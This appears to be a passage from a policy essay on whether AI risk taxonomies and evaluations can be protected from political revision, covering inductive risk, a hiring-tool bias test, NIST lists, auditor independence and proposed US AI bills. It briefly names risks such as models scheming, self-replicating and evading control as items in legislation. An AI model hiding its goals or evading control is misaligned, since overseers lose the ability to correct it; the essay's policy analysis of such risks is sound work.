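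The growth of testing for catastrophic risks is another explanation, and probably an important one for the leading developers. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing such risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly build those frameworks into reporting requirements. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were testing for frontier risks, but that the range of risks was still narrow and outside reviews were far from independent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Google DeepMind had widened its framework to include manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and the use of models inside the company.

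Reuel and colleagues left weapons and hacking out of their seven subjects. Suppose a developer has ten people testing models and moves four of them from bias to biological weapons. Its score for social impact would fall even though it was testing as much as before. The developer might have moved them because its models had become more dangerous, because new laws required reports on catastrophic risks, or because bias had become awkward to discuss. Governments were telling their own testers at the time to concentrate on weapons and hacking, so political pressure and technical evidence were both reasons to make the same move. To tell which one led to it, a researcher would need to know what the four people had been working on and who decided to move them, and companies rarely publish that.

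## Whether a risk taxonomy can be insulated from politics

No list of risks can be completely insulated from politics, because anyone who writes one decides which harms deserve more attention. A company makes the same kind of decision when it moves four of its ten testers from bias to biological weapons. A more realistic goal is to ensure that each risk is measured honestly and that outsiders can see who changed the list and why. Several arrangements can help, although most would have failed in at least one of the earlier cases.

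### Why somebody has to choose

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence inductive risk. Richard Rudner made the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, published in 1953, the year of the battery dispute. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, which statistics can't determine. For example, people rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

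Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could leave this decision to others by reporting only how probable a hypothesis was. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that the judgments start much earlier. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue at different times disagreed about how many contained tumours. Counting the doubtful cases risks overstating the danger, and ignoring them risks understating it. Any probability calculated later depends on those counts.

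Whoever writes a taxonomy chooses what people will look for. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, describes how nursing researchers in Iowa listed the things nurses do, including using humour to help a patient cope. Hospitals had tended to overlook work that had no name on a form. The list helped nurses argue for recognition, but it also made their work easier for managers to monitor. A harm missing from an AI risk list is easy to overlook in the same way, even if it is as common as the harms on the list.

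Even when each harm is given a number, someone has to choose which harms to count. Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform as rival agencies and other opponents attacked its projects. Uniform rules made it harder to accuse the engineers of favouritism, but somebody still had to choose which benefits to include.

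### Testing the separation on a hiring tool

Many people who accept this would still separate choosing what to measure from measuring it. Douglas defends a version of that view. She thinks values can properly guide which research people do and help them decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a result is never a reason to believe it. On this view, elected officials could decide whether to test for bias, and the testers would report whatever they found.

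The hiring tool discussed earlier recommended 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. A tester who uses the common cut-off of 5% will report a significant difference, while one who uses 1% won't, even though both have counted correctly. The stricter tester will make fewer false accusations but miss more real discrimination. Choosing a cut-off therefore involves the choice Rudner described, and it is part of the measurement.

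The result also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose half the women are under 40, and the tool recommends 25 of those 50 but only 10 of the 50 older women. Compared with men, the impact ratio is 1.0 for younger women and 0.40 for older women. A tester who compares only men and women will report 0.70 and miss that the entire disparity falls on older women.

The separation is therefore incomplete, but a weaker version is possible. A tester can fix the groups and the cut-off before seeing the data, so that nobody can pick them to suit the result. The tester can also publish the counts and the margin of error, so that a reader who prefers another cut-off can apply it. Here, a 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The tool recommended 35 women, and reporting 45 would be false under any cut-off.

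Galdon Clavell and colleagues are open about the value judgments in their grading of privacy leaks. They call their severity thresholds a first-pass calibration and add that, in regulated settings, a single proven leak may deserve a higher grade whatever the leak rate. A client who finds this too strict can at least see which judgment to dispute.

This makes improper pressure easier to recognise on a test than on a list. An official who cancels a bias test has set a priority, which may be a bad one, but an official who sees the 3% figure and then tells the testers to use a 1% cut-off has corrupted the result.

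### The case for letting governments revise the list

Elected governments, unlike NIST's staff, answer to voters for their priorities. The original lists also contained political choices. NIST gave workforce diversity its own heading in the AI RMF. It left speculative risks out of the Generative AI Profile, and people worried about loss of control could reasonably call that omission political. If later governments couldn't change such choices, the first administration to write a list would bind all later ones.

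European legislators openly revised their own list of high-risk AI uses. Golpayegani and colleagues count seven versions of the AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024, as the Commission, the member states and the Parliament negotiated. The Commission can still amend the list through delegated acts, which are changes the law lets it make unless the Parliament or the member states object. Few people would call this interference, because legislators are supposed to decide what a law covers.

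This is a good argument for allowing revisions, but a government should still explain them and respect the evidence. American courts take roughly this position on binding rules. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the government could not scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without a reasoned explanation. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), it added that an agency doesn't have to prove its new policy is better than the old one. A new administration can therefore change a rule if it admits the change and gives a reason that fits the facts.

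An agency could justify dropping a bias test by saying it would rather spend the money on weapons testing, but not by saying bias is no longer a problem, unless somebody had measured it. The White House's argument was about free speech, so by this standard it gave an adequate reason for removing misinformation from the AI RMF but not for removing climate change. Courts would probably not apply the rulings behind this standard to a voluntary framework, so NIST is under less pressure to explain a deletion from the AI RMF than another agency would be to explain a deletion from a seat-belt rule.

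### Fixed terms, independent money and committees

A fixed term protects an official from dismissal for an unwelcome finding. If the law had let Sinclair Weeks remove Allen Astin only for misconduct, Weeks would have had to identify misconduct in the battery tests, but he could still have impounded the Bureau's circular. A fixed term would not have kept the NSA's constants out of the Dual_EC standard, because nobody had to threaten NIST's managers to get them in.

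The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, is one of the best-protected officials in Washington, serving a single 15-year term and removable only by Congress. GAO was able to publish its comparison of the official carbon values in 2020, while President Trump, who had lowered them, was in office. Fixed terms in the executive branch offer less protection. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to remove members of two federal employment boards before their terms ended, while lawsuits over the dismissals continued.

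Independent funding such as FASB's compulsory fee protects a standards body from companies but not from Congress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. The leading AI developers would fund it, and it would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026) objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that this would place the measurement inside the institutions it is supposed to measure. A compulsory fee would answer only part of his objection, because companies would still choose which models to submit.

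Consensus bodies spread control among many countries. A draft ISO standard generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating national members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The White House therefore can't delete a subject from ISO/IEC 42001 on its own. But many delegates work for companies that can afford to send them, and governments can send experts too. Broad membership also didn't stop ISO from adopting the flawed Dual_EC algorithm in 2005, before NIST did.

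Several of America's allies later resisted two NSA ciphers, partly because of Dual_EC, and in 2018 ISO kept the ciphers out of one of its encryption standards. Standards committees are also open to commercial pressure. In 2007 a Microsoft employee in Sweden offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and backed the company's document format. The Swedish standards body annulled the committee's vote, officially because one participant had voted twice.

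Committees are also slow. Golpayegani and colleagues report that European standards bodies have missed the deadline for the full set of technical standards that companies need to apply the AI Act. A body that takes years to add a risk will probably take years to remove one, which is a benefit only if the original list was good.

### Fixing the list in law

The simplest way to keep an agency's deletions from changing a law is for the law to cite a dated edition of the standard, which Colorado and Texas didn't do. But this would have been harmful with Dual_EC, because a law citing the 2006 standard would have kept approving the suspect constants after NIST withdrew them. Choosing the edition can also be political, as when Trump sent agencies back to the 2003 version of Circular A-4.

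A legislature can instead write the risks into the statute. Several proposals before Congress would do this, and they differ widely in what they would protect.

| Proposal | Risks named or directly addressed | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Weapons potential, self-replication, scheming, automated AI development | A federal programme |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (2025) | Discrimination in important decisions | Independent auditors in many cases |
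| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Licensed private organisations |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Biological weapons, evading control, cyberattacks | Registered private evaluators |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Rapid growth in capabilities, AI research without human oversight | Government evaluators inside companies |

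The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has the widest list, since its opening also mentions civil liberties and labour markets. But that passage is a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion. The U.S. Senate text is more specific about a plan the programme would have to send Congress, which would cover matters such as self-replication and scheming (a model hiding what it is trying to do). The Congressional Research Service notes that the civil rights bill would require evaluation before some models go into use. That bill is the only proposal in the table that would clearly protect a bias test.

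The others would mostly protect risks that no government has tried to delete. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million women would not count. The bill would be more useful for loss of control, because Congress would have named that risk. Without the bill, an official could call loss of control speculative and drop it from CAISI's work.

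Small changes in such a definition can affect which harms count. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by two of the House members behind FRONTIER. The state laws require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, but the draft didn't. If a model helped 30 unconnected poisoners who each killed two people, the 60 deaths could count under the draft but not under the state laws. FRONTIER's July version restored the words "single incident", so the deaths wouldn't count under that version either.

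Numbers in a statute also go out of date. The July bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it would let the responsible official raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train today. If better methods halve that, an equally dangerous successor would need 0.75 × 10^26 and fall outside the law. Only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it, and its members couldn't agree on a discount rate in the carbon dispute.

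Congress can require a test that no one yet knows how to perform. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. The officials or auditors who later develop those methods will make many of the choices that the statute appeared to settle.

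The FRONTIER bill would leave a particularly large value judgment to auditors. It treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose two auditors agree on the model's benefits to medicine and on a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contributes to 1,000 deaths. One could still approve the model and the other reject it without either making a technical mistake.

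### Reasons for every deletion

A rule could require an agency to publish the exact words it plans to delete, the reason, the evidence and the tests that depend on those words before it removes a risk. The agency would then have to take comments and answer the main ones. Under such a rule, NIST would have had to give a reason of its own for removing climate change from the AI RMF.

The July FRONTIER bill contains parts of this. Its regulations would go through the normal notice-and-comment process, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the official's rulemaking power as narrow. The official would also have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result with its basis. A large developer that made a significant change to its safety framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have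 to justify dropping a category such as persuasion, as long as the category fell within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

Comment periods favour people with time and money, as FASB found with stock options. An agency can also collect comments and ignore them. NIST knew about the possible back door in Dual_EC before it published the standard. Requiring NIST to answer that objection publicly would probably have helped more than another round of comments, since the agency would have had to say where the constants came from or admit that it couldn't.

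Requiring months of notice for every correction would slow technical work, so an agency could fix errors and add new attacks to the taxonomy quickly, and keep the full procedure for deletions and narrower definitions. A determined administration could still remove a subject by writing an adequate explanation, but the delay would give auditors and state legislators time to decide whether to keep the old item.

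### Who sets the test and who runs it

People who write a standard and also judge whether a model meets it are unlikely to notice their own mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating the two jobs under Executive Order 14409 by bringing in defence research centres. It compares its plan with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services.

Separation helped little with Dual_EC because the laboratories that certified products could not question the standard itself. An assessor of AI models would need permission to report both whether a model reached a benchmark's threshold and whether the benchmark is badly designed.

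The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar centre for the Commerce Department. It says that a long partnership with one agency keeps such centres in line with government priorities, while their independent status lets them provide objective analysis. A centre can meet both aims when it tests whether a model can write a computer virus, but the aims conflict when it decides what to test, because a centre that follows official priorities would have had no reason to start a bias programme in 2025.

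Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. He wants CAISI to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and the tracing of synthetic material. Federal buyers could then ask a vendor what it had tested, how it had done so and how uncertain the results were. He responds to the concern that publication would help attackers by noting that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public.

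Published tests would make political changes much easier to see, and a university could keep running a test after CAISI stopped. Taylor's example for purchasing is less reassuring, because it is the NIST programme that certified products containing Dual_EC. Openness allowed outsiders to find that flaw, but NIST took years to act on it. Bias is not among Taylor's starting subjects, so someone in government would have to add it.

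*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would check the models and whether the government would set binding standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks. The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations but set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards.

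SAFE probably offers the best access, because an evaluator inside a company can test a model before anyone uses it. It also offers the least protection from politics, because the government would write the standards and run the tests, and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block a release. Weeks held that office in 1953. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and a later official could use that power harshly against one company and never against another. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to begin, according to Hashim and colleagues.

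A coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 took the risk from government less seriously than the risk from industry. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), it asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, and for compulsory independent audits. This would stop developers from choosing their own tests, but the next administration could still change them.

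### Who pays the outside tester

An auditor with three equally large clients can lose a third of its income by giving one of them a failing result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please developers who might hire it next year. Safety advocates had a different complaint, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes.

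Under the stronger rules in the July version of FRONTIER, private verifiers would need a licence, would have to disclose their funding, and could lose the licence if they stopped being independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, adds that GAO would report every year on whether that independence had lasted. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences, so a verifier that criticised a company the administration favoured would have to worry about that official as well as the company.

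Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that Anthropic's draft allows.

Congress could avoid both problems by funding evaluations itself and assigning them to the Government Accountability Office or a similar office. Such an office could have kept testing for bias after the executive branch lost interest. But it would still depend on Congress, which had its own Office of Technology Assessment until a new majority defunded it in 1995.

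Another option is to have opposing parties fund the work jointly. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has taken its core funding from both the EPA and the motor industry since 1980. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two disputed studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and broadly confirmed their findings. Because both sponsors funded the institute, neither could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. An AI institute funded this way would withstand pressure from one sponsor better than pressure from both, and in 2025 the government and several developers both had reasons to give less attention to bias.

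### Keeping several lists

None of these arrangements makes a single list safe from political revision, so it helps to have several lists. A crosswalk shows an auditor which lists still contain a risk after another drops it. Of the seven frameworks that Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched to leaks of personal data, four are exact matches. NIST's data privacy category is a close match, and the EU AI Act is only a narrow one because the relevant clause concerns attacks on confidentiality. If the exact matches disappeared, a company could argue that the European clause doesn't cover a chatbot that leaks an address without being attacked.

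Golpayegani and colleagues point out that most AI risk taxonomies are ordinary papers, which computers can't easily compare. They helped add a shared AI vocabulary to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group maintains by consensus. With taxonomies written in that vocabulary, a program could flag a risk's removal the day an agency made the change. It would be worse at spotting when an agency narrowed a risk's definition but kept its name.

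Having alternatives limited the damage when the federal government withdrew its carbon values, because states kept using them. It helped less with encryption, where the 2006 standard offered three alternatives to Dual_EC but many customers used their software's default. A company that can choose among risk lists may also pick the weakest, unless the law sets a minimum, as Colorado's original act did for frameworks it didn't name.

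Federal law could remove this protection by overriding state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted such an override. By December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Under such a law, California could require tests that Washington had dropped, at least from companies that want to do business in the state.

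Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, so Congress may not pass any of them soon. Until one becomes law, the states' lists depend mainly on how the states use them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects how California carries out its law on the most advanced models to affect AI policy well beyond the state. That law covers catastrophic risks, so it would do little to preserve a test for bias in hiring, which California protects through its employment rules.
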